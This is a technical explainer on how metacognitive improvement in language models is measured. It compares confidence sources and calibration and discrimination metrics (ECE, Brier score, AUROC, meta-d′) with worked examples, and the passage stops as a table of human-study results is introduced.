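# Measuring metacognitive improvement in language models: benchmarks and metrics

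## What it means for a language model to judge itself better

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. A student who senses that she may have misremembered a date is monitoring, and if she then looks it up, she is exercising control. The child psychologist John Flavell coined the word in the 1970s, according to the metacognition entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS). Researchers now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. These models can give a false answer as fluently as a true one. Many research groups therefore try to train or prompt them to judge better how likely their own answers are to be correct, and the size of the gain they report depends a good deal on how they measure it.

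The usual framework comes from the study of human memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, split thinking into an object level, which does the remembering or reasoning, and a meta level, which keeps an updated model of the object level. Monitoring carries information from the object level to the meta level, and control carries instructions back. Control provides no information by itself, so a system that regulates itself must also monitor itself. People are not especially good at combining the two. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens recount, students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it on a coming test, and they then recalled 49% of the items. The figure alone doesn't show whether they misjudged their memory or stopped studying too early.

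"Metacognition" has no settled meaning for language models. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field and found several definitions. Some researchers mean a model's ability to evaluate its own competence from its internal representations. Others mean assessing whether the model knows something, and one author requires that a model maintain its performance by changing strategy when the task changes. Many use the word for any step in which a model reflects on an answer and revises it. This loose usage makes studies hard to compare, because a model can correct a wrong answer without ever estimating how likely it was to be right. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) address the problem by asking of every finding what the model monitors, how researchers know this, and whether the result controls what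 the model does next.

Most of the measurements concern monitoring and use confidence, an estimate of the probability that a particular answer is correct. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from uncertainty, the spread of belief over all the possible answers. These measurements don't require a view on whether a model has inner experience. Nelson and Narens treated people's reports about their own minds as data with distortions, as a specialist in optics might examine a telescope instead of trusting the view through it. Researchers can treat a model's confidence the same way, since anyone with an answer key can check it.

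### One question, from answer to score

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) uses questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. One of them is "In which English county was Henry 1st born?", and the reference answer is Yorkshire. Suppose a model answers "Yorkshire" with a confidence of 0.90. A grader compares the answer with the reference and records a 1. The grader would record a 0 if the model answered "Kent" with the same confidence.

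One such pair shows very little, since a 90% forecast allows for the occasional miss. So the researchers collected pairs over 559 test questions and computed two scores. Expected calibration error (ECE) is found by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so zero is best. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, and 0.5 means the confidence is uninformative. The researchers then trained the model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to state its confidence better and ran the test again. ECE fell from 0.41 to 0.08 and AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.83. The share of right answers barely changed across this and two other test sets.

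Each step in this measurement involves a choice. The grader was another language model, GPT-4o, because a short answer can be correctly worded in more than one way. In an earlier comparison on 336 TriviaQA questions, it agreed with human graders 97% of the time. The choice of questions probably had a larger effect. Steyvers and colleagues removed some of the questions on which the model gave the same answer every time, from both the training and test data, and this lowered the model's accuracy. Before training, the model's stated confidence clustered around values such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 whatever the question, so harder questions widened the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. With an ordinary sample of TriviaQA questions, the error before training would probably have been smaller, and so would the improvement.

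### Where the confidence comes from

The most direct way to get a confidence score from a model is to ask for one. The probability of being correct that the model states in its output is called verbalized confidence. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, ask for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model instead answers first, then sees the question again with its full response and rates that response from 0 to 100. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes asking the model to estimate its chances before it answers, which makes the estimate a judgement about the question. Stated probabilities can also carry almost no information. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards,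 report close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when the prompt simply asks for a percentage.

Users seldom ask a model for a numerical confidence rating and instead judge its confidence from its wording. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) sorts replies into hedged ("I think"), qualified ("likely") and assertive ("definitely"), and counts a plain statement as qualified. The two raters at first agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.498 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). They reached 1.0 after rereading the definitions and scoring the replies again, as their protocol allowed. Hedging words can therefore carry information about confidence, though the raters' agreement depended partly on the definitions.

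A researcher with access to a model's probabilities can measure its confidence without relying on its wording. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and token confidence is a score computed from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher only needs the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Hu and colleagues explain why free text is harder. The same answer can be written as different strings, such as "Yorkshire" and "the county of Yorkshire", which split the probability between them. Training on human preferences also distorts the probabilities, and they cannot be summed over every possible correct string. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes one way around this, called P(True). A second prompt asks the model whether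 its answer is true, and the confidence is the probability of "true" as against "false". *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) adapts the method to conversations by asking whether the information given so far is enough to determine the answer.

Repeated sampling measures confidence without access to the model's probabilities. The researcher asks the model the same question ten or twenty times, with some randomness in the output, and counts how often the answers match. If six answers out of ten are "Yorkshire", the confidence is 0.6. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes the intuition that a confident model should give stable answers. But a model that has absorbed a common misconception may repeat it every time. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, and when the answers are free text, a person or a program has to decide which ones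 match. Steyvers and colleagues used a language model for that too.

Finally, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) to predict whether its answer is correct. They train the probe on answers that a grader has already marked right or wrong. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites linear probes with AUROC between 0.6 and 0.8 on items where stated confidence was close to chance. This suggests that the model contains usable information that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. However, part of the skill may lie in the probe. Van Duijn and colleagues raise this doubt about an experiment on the board game Othello, where a nonlinear probe might itself have worked out the position of the pieces.

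Because these signals differ, an intervention can improve one without changing another. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sensibly scores a single training method in three ways and reports gains on each. But the three scores are less distinct than their names suggest, because they all depend on the model's stated confidence, which the training was meant to improve. The "token probability" version uses the probabilities of the digits in that stated confidence, and the "self-consistency" version averages the stated confidence over the samples that agree.

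### What researchers change

An intervention is any training, prompting or post-processing step meant to improve a model's judgement of its own answers. Prompting takes the least work, since it changes only the instructions. A prompt may tell the model to reason step by step before it states its confidence as a number. Liu and colleagues survey work in which the prompt tells the model that it has good metacognition.

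Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the desired output. For each question, Steyvers and colleagues sampled ten answers from the model and used the most common one as the target answer. They set the target confidence to how often the model was right at that level of agreement, with a little random noise. Because the target answers came from the model itself and not from an answer key, the training added no new facts, so one would expect accuracy to stay flat.

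In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a reward strengthens the better ones, so what the model learns depends on what is rewarded. If the reward depends only on correctness, a lucky guess receives as much as a well-founded answer, and Hu and colleagues note that such all-or-nothing rewards damage calibration. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* proposes making the reward depend on stated confidence as well, through a proper scoring rule, under which an honest probability receives the highest reward on average.

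Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence scores without changing the model. The researcher uses a set of graded answers to fit a simple function that remaps the scores, so that a raw 0.9 might become 0.6. Hu and colleagues name Platt scaling, isotonic regression and temperature scaling as the classic versions. Machine-learning papers often use "calibration" for both this procedure and the property it is meant to produce, which regularly causes confusion. The remapping normally keeps the scores in the same order, so it can correct scores that are consistently too high, but it doesn't make them better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. A fall in ECE after expensive training is much less impressive if recalibrating the original model would have achieved the same.

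### What can improve

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a benchmark for self-monitoring, treats producing a correct answer and monitoring whether it is correct as different problems that call for different interventions. Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, measures performance on the first problem. The second has several parts.

A model that gets 60 of 100 trivia questions right and gives every answer 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches its accuracy. But since every answer has the same confidence, the score doesn't help identify the 40 wrong ones. If the model instead gave each right answer 95% and each wrong answer 90%, its discrimination would be perfect, because any cut-off between the two values would separate right answers from wrong ones. Its calibration would still be poor, because every answer given 90% confidence would be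 wrong. In practice, an intervention can improve discrimination while worsening calibration. After Steyvers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini, it separated right answers from wrong ones better on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.10 to 0.18.

Psychologists call discrimination metacognitive sensitivity. They also use metacognitive efficiency, which is discrimination adjusted for how well the person or model does the task itself. They adjust for task performance because someone with better evidence for their answers will usually have more informative confidence too, even without any special talent for self-judgement.

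The control half of metacognition is using confidence to guide decisions. A model that acts as an agent has to choose between answering from memory, using a tool such as a search engine, and handing the question to a person. According to Hu and colleagues, an overconfident model skips searches it needs, while an underconfident one searches for things it could have answered at once. Better confidence estimates do not guarantee better decisions. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that the evidence on control is more limited than the evidence on monitoring, and that models often fail to act on the monitoring signals they have.

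Some researchers pursue another target, which Liu and colleagues call faithful calibration. A model is faithfully calibrated when the confidence it expresses matches its internal confidence, whether or not its answers are correct. For example, a model that gives the same wrong answer in all ten samples and states 100% confidence is faithfully calibrated, but badly calibrated in the ordinary sense.

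A single score can respond to several of these changes at once. A model that attaches 90% confidence to every answer and gets 60% of them right has a gap of 30 points. If further training on trivia raises its accuracy to 75%, the gap and ECE both halve, although the model still attaches 90% to everything and its judgement of its own answers has not changed. Liu and colleagues point out that ECE and the Brier score (the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness) mix discrimination with the overall level of confidence, and that AUROC, which ignores the level, still varies with performance on the task. A Brier score can fall because the model gets more answers right, because its confidence is lower and more realistic, or because it separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

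## What the mathematics of the scores shows

A little algebra separates the possible causes of a lower Brier score, using two numbers for each answer: the confidence c, between 0 and 1, and the grade y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A language model chooses among an enormous number of possible answers, but once it has chosen, its confidence concerns the yes-or-no question of whether that answer is right. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) makes the same reduction for image classifiers. Results about yes-or-no forecasts therefore apply to both.

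Suppose three models give the same answers to 100 questions, and 60 of those answers are right. The original model states 95% confidence in every answer, and the rescaled model states 60%. The discriminating model states 90% confidence in 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% in the other 50, of which 15 are right. All three have the same accuracy, so any difference between their scores comes from their stated confidence.

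### Five scores for the same answers

ECE depends on groups of answers with similar confidence, usually called bins. If group k contains nₖ of the n answers, with mean confidence cₖ and accuracy aₖ, then

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · |aₖ − cₖ|

The original model has one group and a gap of |0.60 − 0.95|, so its ECE is 0.35. The rescaled model has one group and no gap, so its ECE is 0. The discriminating model has two groups, and in both the accuracy equals the stated confidence, so its ECE is also 0.

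The Brier score needs no groups, because it compares each confidence directly with the grade:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The original model's squared error is (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 on each right answer and 0.95² = 0.9025 on each wrong one. The average over 60 right and 40 wrong answers is 0.3625.

The log score, which machine-learning papers often call log loss or negative log-likelihood, uses the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened:

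Log score = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln cᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − cᵢ)]

Lower is also better for the log score. A single answer can add at most 1 to the sum behind the Brier score, but the log score has no such limit. A wrong answer adds 3.0 at 95% confidence, 4.6 at 99% and infinity at 100%. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, fit a recalibration method by minimising this score, and they point out how strongly it penalises confidence in wrong predictions. Language models often state 100% confidence, so researchers have to cap the confidence before they compute the score, and the result depends on the cap. The same wrong answer adds 4.6 with a cap of 99% and 6.9 with a cap of 99.9%.

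AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ · tied pairs) / all pairs

With 60 right and 40 wrong answers, there are 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The discriminating model gives the right answer higher confidence in 1,575 pairs, the wrong answer higher confidence in 75, and both the same confidence in 750. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or about 0.81.

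The Brier skill score compares a model with the constant forecaster, which gives every answer a confidence equal to the overall accuracy a. The constant forecaster's own Brier score is a(1 − a), so

Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score / [a(1 − a)]

A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the constant forecaster, and a negative score is worse.

| Score | Original (95% on all) | Rescaled (60% on all) | Discriminating (90% or 30%) |
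|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.3625 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Log score | 1.23 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| Brier skill score | −0.51 | 0 | 0.375 |

### Why honest confidence gets the best score

The Brier score and the log score are proper scoring rules, the kind that favour an honest probability. Both are also strictly proper, which in Berta, Braun and colleagues' *V-ECE* (2026) means that no other report does as well. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If an answer is right with probability p and the model states c, the expected cost is

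p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on what the model states, and the first is zero only when c = p. For p = 0.6, a model that states 60% receives an average penalty of 0.24, and one that states 95% receives 0.3625, as in the table.

Squaring the difference between confidence and grade matters. If the penalty were the absolute difference, a model with a 60% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60% confidence, but only 0.40 for reporting 100%. A model trained on that penalty would learn to claim certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

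ECE has a different weakness. Suppose a model can distinguish answers that are 90% likely to be correct from an equal number that are 30% likely, but states 60% confidence in all of them. Its ECE is still zero, so a training reward based on ECE alone would give it no incentive to state 90% and 30% instead. Its Brier score would be 0.09 worse than if it had stated those probabilities.

### The constant forecaster

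Two lines show that the constant forecaster has perfect calibration and no discrimination:

All answers form one group with mean confidence a and accuracy a, so ECE = |a − a| = 0.

Every pair of a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so AUROC = ½.

Versions of this example are common. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes a model that labels all ten pictures as cats with 70% confidence, when seven of them are cats. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses a random guesser that has an accuracy of 25% and an ECE of zero on four-option questions.

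Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned language models that had become overconfident after training on human preferences, reducing their ECE from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51%. This is a large reduction, but a forecaster that gave the same confidence for every answer could match it with a good estimate of each model's accuracy. The paper also defines a critical accuracy above which, in its framework, zero ECE is impossible. This limit must come from the kinds of model the framework considers, because remapping the confidence after the model has chosen its answer can bring ECE to zero at any accuracy.

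### Splitting the Brier score

To see where an improvement in the Brier score comes from, group the answers by stated confidence. By the same algebra as before, the average cost within group k is (cₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ). The variance of all the grades, a(1 − a), also has two parts, the average variance inside the groups and the spread of the group accuracies around a:

a(1 − a) = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · aₖ(1 − aₖ) + Σₖ (nₖ/n) · (aₖ − a)²

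Substituting one equation into the other gives

Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · (cₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/n) · (aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first sum is the squared calibration error. The second is the resolution, which measures how far each group's accuracy departs from the overall accuracy. It has a minus sign because resolution lowers the score. The last term, the base-rate variance, depends only on how many answers are right. Kumar and colleagues merge the last two terms into one they call sharpness, and cite meteorological work from 1973 for the split. The equation is exact when all the answers in a group have the same confidence. With wider bins, differences in confidence within each bin leave a remainder.

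For the original model the three terms are 0.1225, 0 and 0.24. Rescaling removes the 0.1225, and discrimination then adds a resolution of 0.09, which lowers the score to 0.15. Rescaling therefore accounts for 58% of the total improvement of 0.2125, and discrimination for 42%. These shares depend on the score. Under the log score, rescaling accounts for 73% of the improvement, because that score heavily penalizes the original model's 40 confident errors. Rescaling accounts for all of the improvement in ECE and none of the improvement in AUROC.

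A paper that compared only the original and the discriminating model would report a fall in ECE from 0.35 to 0, the same fall it would report if the researchers had merely replaced every 95% with 60%. But the discriminating model is much more useful, because a user can set aside its 30% answers for checking and would find 35 of the 40 errors among them. Standard recalibration could not have separated the errors in this way because, as Heiss and colleagues note, it leaves the ranking of cases unchanged.

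The split also gives a second formula for the Brier skill score: it equals resolution minus calibration error, divided by the base-rate variance. A model can therefore discriminate well and still have a skill score near zero. If the discriminating model stated 100% and 70% instead of 90% and 30%, its AUROC would still be 0.81, but its calibration error would rise to 0.085, nearly cancelling the resolution of 0.09 and leaving a skill score of 0.02. Recalibration on labelled answers could recover almost all of the lost skill, but it could not produce a comparable gain for a constant forecaster with a similar skill score.

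### When only the accuracy changes

A rise in accuracy alone can also improve some of the scores. If the original model still states 95% confidence every time but gets 75 of the 100 questions right, ECE falls from 0.35 to 0.20 and the Brier score from 0.3625 to 0.2275, while AUROC stays at 0.5. Even the Brier skill score rises, from −0.51 to −0.21, because the stated 95% is closer to the model's actual accuracy.

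The same change can make ECE worse and the Brier score better. If the rescaled model goes from 60 right answers to 75 while its confidence stays at 60%, its ECE worsens from 0 to 0.15 and its Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.21.

Brier scores from test sets of different difficulty are even harder to compare. A constant forecaster with 90% accuracy has a Brier score of 0.09, which beats the discriminating model's 0.15 even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier skill score correctly ranks the discriminating model higher, at 0.375 against 0, but it still depends partly on difficulty. Suppose the discriminating model takes an easier test, on which it states 90% confidence for 80 answers and 30% for 20, and is perfectly calibrated in both groups. Its accuracy rises to 78% and its Brier score improves from 0.15 to 0.114, but its skill score drops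 from 0.375 to 0.34 and its AUROC from 0.81 to 0.78, even though its calibration hasn't changed. Adjusting for task performance requires other measures, such as meta-d′ and metacognitive information, which later sections cover.

### Why ECE depends on the bins and the sample size

So far every group has contained answers with identical confidence, but token confidence can differ for every answer, so the researcher has to choose bins. In Pavlovic's example of a classifier's predictions for nine pictures, the ECE is 0.104 with five bins of equal width. With ten bins it is 0.176 or 0.236, depending on whether a confidence of exactly 0.70 belongs to the bin below or the bin above. Nine pictures are far too few for a real test, but values on bin edges are a practical problem for language models because they tend to state round numbers.

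Wide bins can hide errors. If the discriminating model's confidence were reversed, so that it stated 90% on the group with 15 right answers and 30% on the group with 45, its ECE would be 0.60 with two bins. With a single bin, its average confidence and accuracy would both be 60%, so the ECE would be zero. Kumar and colleagues prove that averaging within bins can never raise the calibration error above its true value. They also show that for any set of bins there is a case in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. The effect occurred in practice when they recalibrated an image classifier and measured its error on 25,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection. The error seemed to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

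Small samples, by contrast, inflate ECE. Suppose each answer from the rescaled model has a 60% chance of being right. On a new set of 100 questions, the model will usually get a few more or a few fewer than 60 right, and because ECE uses the absolute gap, chance deviations in either direction count as error. The average ECE is about 0.04, although the model is perfectly calibrated. If its confidence varies slightly around 60%, so that the answers fall into ten bins of ten, the average ECE rises to about 0.12, because the accuracy of ten answers varies much more by chance than the accuracy of a hundred. Kumar and colleagues give the general rule that, with B bins and n answers, the bias in the squared error grows in proportion to B/n.

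*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) tested this bias by simulating a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence scores followed the pattern of a real image classifier. With 200 examples and 15 equal-width bins, ECE came out well above zero over a million repetitions. The bias was largest for the best-calibrated models because ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. If the true gap is 0.35, chance almost never reverses its sign, so overestimates and underestimates average out, but near zero, deviations in either direction count as error. In a before-and-after study, the original model's ECE may therefore be about right while the trained model's is too high, which makes the improvement look somewhat smaller than it is. Comparisons between two well-calibrated models are affected more, because much of each model's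 measured ECE is noise.

Roelofs and colleagues also found that with fewer than 500 examples, they could reliably detect miscalibration only if it exceeded 10%, and that detecting 2% took more than 10,000 examples. These figures are a rough guide because they depend on the distribution of confidence used in the simulation. Chance cannot plausibly explain the fall in ECE that Steyvers and colleagues reported on TriviaQA, but even a perfectly calibrated model might have a measured error close to the remaining 0.08 on a test of 559 questions.

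*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested the verbalized confidence of four open models on the 100 business-ethics questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. With 20 bins, the ECE was 37.26% for Llama-2-7b-chat, 13.92% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 9.02% for Qwen-3-8B and 7.20% for Qwen-3-14B. Confidence intervals for the squared form of the error showed significant miscalibration only for Llama-2. This doesn't prove that the other three are well calibrated, since a test with 100 questions would miss quite large errors.

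The same method can separate a clear improvement from an unclear one. For an image classifier, Sun and colleagues estimated the calibration error before any correction at 7.54%, with an interval from 6.69% to 8.30%. Temperature scaling, a simple recalibration method, reduced it to 1.05%, and training with a different loss function reduced it to 1.19%. Both intervals ran from zero to more than 2%, so both methods clearly helped, but neither was clearly better than the other. Researchers usually compute such intervals with the bootstrap, which recalculates the score on random resamples of the test answers. Sun and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals contain the true error too rarely, especially when that error is small, as it is after a successful intervention.

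### Better estimates of the same error

The easiest repair is to use equal-mass bins, which hold equal numbers of answers. Models tend to give high confidence, so equal-width bins put most answers in the top bin and leave only a handful in the others, where measured accuracy depends mostly on chance. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with equal-mass bins for every binned estimator they tried. The number of bins also matters. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives bounds on the bias for both kinds of bin and uses them to find an optimal number of bins. Roelofs and colleagues instead add bins until accuracy no longer rises steadily from bin to bin, reasoning that a dip probably reflects chance. Their estimator picked the best of three recalibration methods for seven of ten image classifiers, compared with three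 of ten for ordinary ECE.

A debiased estimator keeps the bins and subtracts the error that chance would produce. For the squared calibration error, Kumar and colleagues subtract aₖ(1 − aₖ) / (nₖ − 1) from the squared gap in each bin. In the 100-answer example, this lowers the estimate from 0.1225 to 0.1201 for the original model and from 0 to −0.0024 for the rescaled model. Negative values are normal because an estimate that is right on average for a calibrated model must sometimes fall below zero. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of answers needed for a given relative accuracy grows with the square root of the number of bins, whereas the uncorrected estimate needs a number proportional to the number of bins. The absolute gap in ordinary ECE has no such simple correction. Kumar and colleagues approximate its bias by repeatedly drawing random accuracies for each bin, and *On the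 Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the random draws with a faster integral.

Smoothed ECE replaces bins with a weighted average. At each confidence value, it averages the difference between grade and confidence over neighbouring values, giving closer ones more weight, and then adds up the absolute values of these averages.

Variational estimators treat calibration error as the amount a score would improve if someone recalibrated the confidence perfectly. The original model's Brier score is 0.3625. The best possible remapping replaces 95% with 60% and gives 0.24, and the difference of 0.1225 is the squared calibration error. In practice nobody knows the perfect remapping, so Berta and colleagues fit an approximate one on four fifths of the answers, measure the improvement on the remaining fifth, and rotate until every answer has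 served as test data. They call this method V-ECE. It tends to underestimate calibration error because an imperfect remapping can only make the expected improvement smaller. They adapt it to the absolute error with a special loss, for which the remapping only has to move each confidence in the right direction.

To compare the methods, Berta and colleagues needed cases with a known true error. They took the predictions of 176 yes-or-no classifiers on 22 datasets, used a separate model to learn how accuracy varied with confidence, and drew new labels from that learned relation. For the absolute error, their results table gives these figures:

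| Estimator | Median ratio of estimate to true error | Estimates above the truth | Total absolute error, relative to total true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 1.33 | 88% | 34% |
| ECE, 15 equal-mass bins | 1.21 | 75% | 28% |
| Smoothed ECE | 1.43 | 87% | 37% |
| V-ECE | 0.84 | 27% | 22% |

V-ECE comes closest to the true error, but equal-mass bins give much of the improvement without a more complex method. For the squared error, the debiased estimator did very well, with a median ratio of 0.97, compared with 0.48 for V-ECE and 2.54 for equal-width bins. The paper's text describes V-ECE as significantly better than the debiased estimator for squared error, but its table shows the same total error for both and no significant difference, so the evidence doesn't support preferring either. Most of these classifiers were already well calibrated, with a median true error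 of 0.012, so the ratios would be closer to 1 for a badly overconfident language model.

No method can remove the bias completely. Berta and colleagues prove this with a model that states 50% confidence in every answer. If its true accuracy is θ, its calibration error is |θ − ½|. The average result of any estimator that uses n grades is a polynomial in θ. Polynomials are smooth, so none can equal |θ − ½| everywhere, because that function has a corner at ½. No estimator can therefore be right on average for every value of θ.

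### The case for keeping ECE

ECE is useful as one score among several. It is easier to interpret than the Brier score, since an ECE of 0.08 means that confidence and accuracy differ by eight percentage points on average. Because ECE does not measure discrimination, it also shows whether a user can take the stated confidence at face value, which the Brier score and AUROC leave unclear. Pavlovic notes that some researchers already report the Brier score or the log score alongside ECE.

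Ordinary ECE is better at ranking models than at measuring their calibration error. Berta and colleagues ranked the eight classifiers on each dataset by true and by estimated absolute error. The rank correlation was 0.79 for ECE with equal-width bins and 0.66 for V-ECE, because an overestimate shared by all the models doesn't change their order. This supports using ECE to compare models on one set of questions with one set of bins, but not to compare values from papers with different sample sizes.

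Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counts 82 major metrics, with about ten new ones appearing each year. If every research group switched to its own favourite, results would be harder to compare than they are now.

Researchers can avoid some binning problems when they use verbalized confidence. If a model states only a dozen different values, they can compute the accuracy at each value without bins. Chance still inflates the measured calibration error when few answers share a value, but the error no longer depends on the choice of bin edges, and errors at different stated values can't cancel out. Publishing the number of answers and the accuracy at each value would also let readers compute ECE, the Brier score and AUROC themselves.

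## Laboratory studies of people: measures and training trials

Psychologists usually use signal detection theory, a model of how people tell two kinds of stimulus apart, to keep task difficulty from distorting scores such as AUROC. They have also run controlled trials of whether training improves confidence judgements. One widely discussed improvement looked much less secure after other researchers re-examined it.

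### Sensitivity and the response criterion

*The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* (Haddara and Rahnev, 2022) describes an experiment in which people saw a grid of 49 letters for half a second and decided whether it held more Xs or more Os. Signal detection theory treats a person's impression of a grid as a single number, which tends to be higher when the grid holds more Xs. Noise in perception makes this number vary between trials, so the values for grids with more Xs and grids with more Os form two overlapping bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1 in the simplest version of the theory. Sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves. The person answers "X" when the number exceeds a cut-off called the response criterion, c, which is measured from the midpoint between the two centres.

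Two proportions are enough to estimate both numbers. The hit rate is the share of X grids that the person calls "X", and the false-alarm rate is the share of O grids that the person calls "X". Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ · [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. Suppose Anna sees 100 grids of each kind and answers "X" to 84 of the X grids and 16 of the O grids. Her d′ is 2.0 and her criterion is 0. Ben answers "X" to 93 of the X grids and 31 of the O grids. His d′ is also 2.0, but his criterion is −0.5 because he favours "X". Anna gets 168 answers right and Ben gets 162, although they can tell the grids apart equally well.

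### From confidence ratings to meta-d′

Suppose Anna also rates her confidence in each answer as high or low. An impression far from the criterion is better evidence than one close to it, so an ideal observer reports high confidence only when the impression is far enough away. Since the answer and the rating come from the same impression, d′ limits how well confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives the example of a person who performs at chance, whose right answers are lucky guesses that introspection could not identify.

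Task performance has a large effect on AUROC. Under signal detection theory, an unbiased ideal observer with a d′ of 1 gets 69% of answers right and has an AUROC of 0.66, while one with a d′ of 2 gets 84% right and has an AUROC of 0.80. Both observers make perfect use of their evidence, so the gain of 0.14 comes entirely from doing better at the task.

Meta-d′ runs this calculation in reverse: it is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. The researcher first counts how often each rating goes with right and wrong answers. A program then tries different values of d′ and different confidence cut-offs, keeping the response bias fixed, until the ideal observer's ratings match the observed ones as closely as possible. Because meta-d′ has the same units as d′, the researcher can divide one by the other:

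M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

An ideal observer with Anna's d′ of 2 who gives high confidence to 59% of right answers would also give it to 14% of wrong ones. Suppose Anna gives high confidence to 59% of her right answers but 26% of her wrong ones. An ideal observer with a d′ of only 1.4 would produce that pattern, so Anna's meta-d′ is 1.4 and her M-ratio is 0.7. Fleming and Lau interpret an M-ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of the available evidence is lost between the decision and the confidence rating. But Anna made only 32 errors, so her M-ratio is 0.7 rather than 1 because she gave high confidence to about four more of them.

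In a simulation in *HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017), adding noise to the confidence ratings but not to the decisions lowered the M-ratio to about 0.64 and left d′ at 2, as expected if the ratio measures metacognition separately from task performance. The ratio can exceed 1, for example when a person keeps processing the stimulus after answering and realises that the answer was wrong.

### How well the measures work

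The M-ratio became the dominant measure largely because researchers assumed it had desirable properties. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared it with 16 alternatives on six public datasets of two-choice visual tasks, with between 10 and 484 people in each. Five of the 17 measures make no adjustment for task performance: AUROC, meta-d′, two correlations between confidence and correctness, and the difference in mean confidence between right and wrong answers. Another ten take each of these five and either divide it by the value expected of an ideal observer (as the M-ratio does) or subtract that value from it. The remaining two, meta-noise and meta-uncertainty, come from explicit models of how confidence goes wrong.

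To check validity, Rahnev altered the confidence ratings on a small share of trials, lowering them by one point if the answer was right and raising them by one point if it was wrong. All 17 measures fell, as valid measures should. In one dataset, meta-d′ dropped from 1.14 to 0.98 with 2% of trials altered and to 0.72 with 6%. He then measured precision by dividing the fall by the measure's ordinary fluctuation between batches of trials. Sixteen measures were about equally precise, while meta-uncertainty was little more than half as precise. The number of trials affected precision more than the choice of measure did. Altering 2% of trials moved the average measure by 0.35 standard deviations in batches of 50 trials and by 1.04 in batches of 400.

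Rahnev tested dependence on task performance by comparing easy and hard trials. He tested dependence on confidence bias by recoding the same ratings to lean toward the top or bottom of the scale. The table gives his effect sizes as Cohen's d, the average change divided by its standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Gamma is a rank correlation between confidence and correctness.

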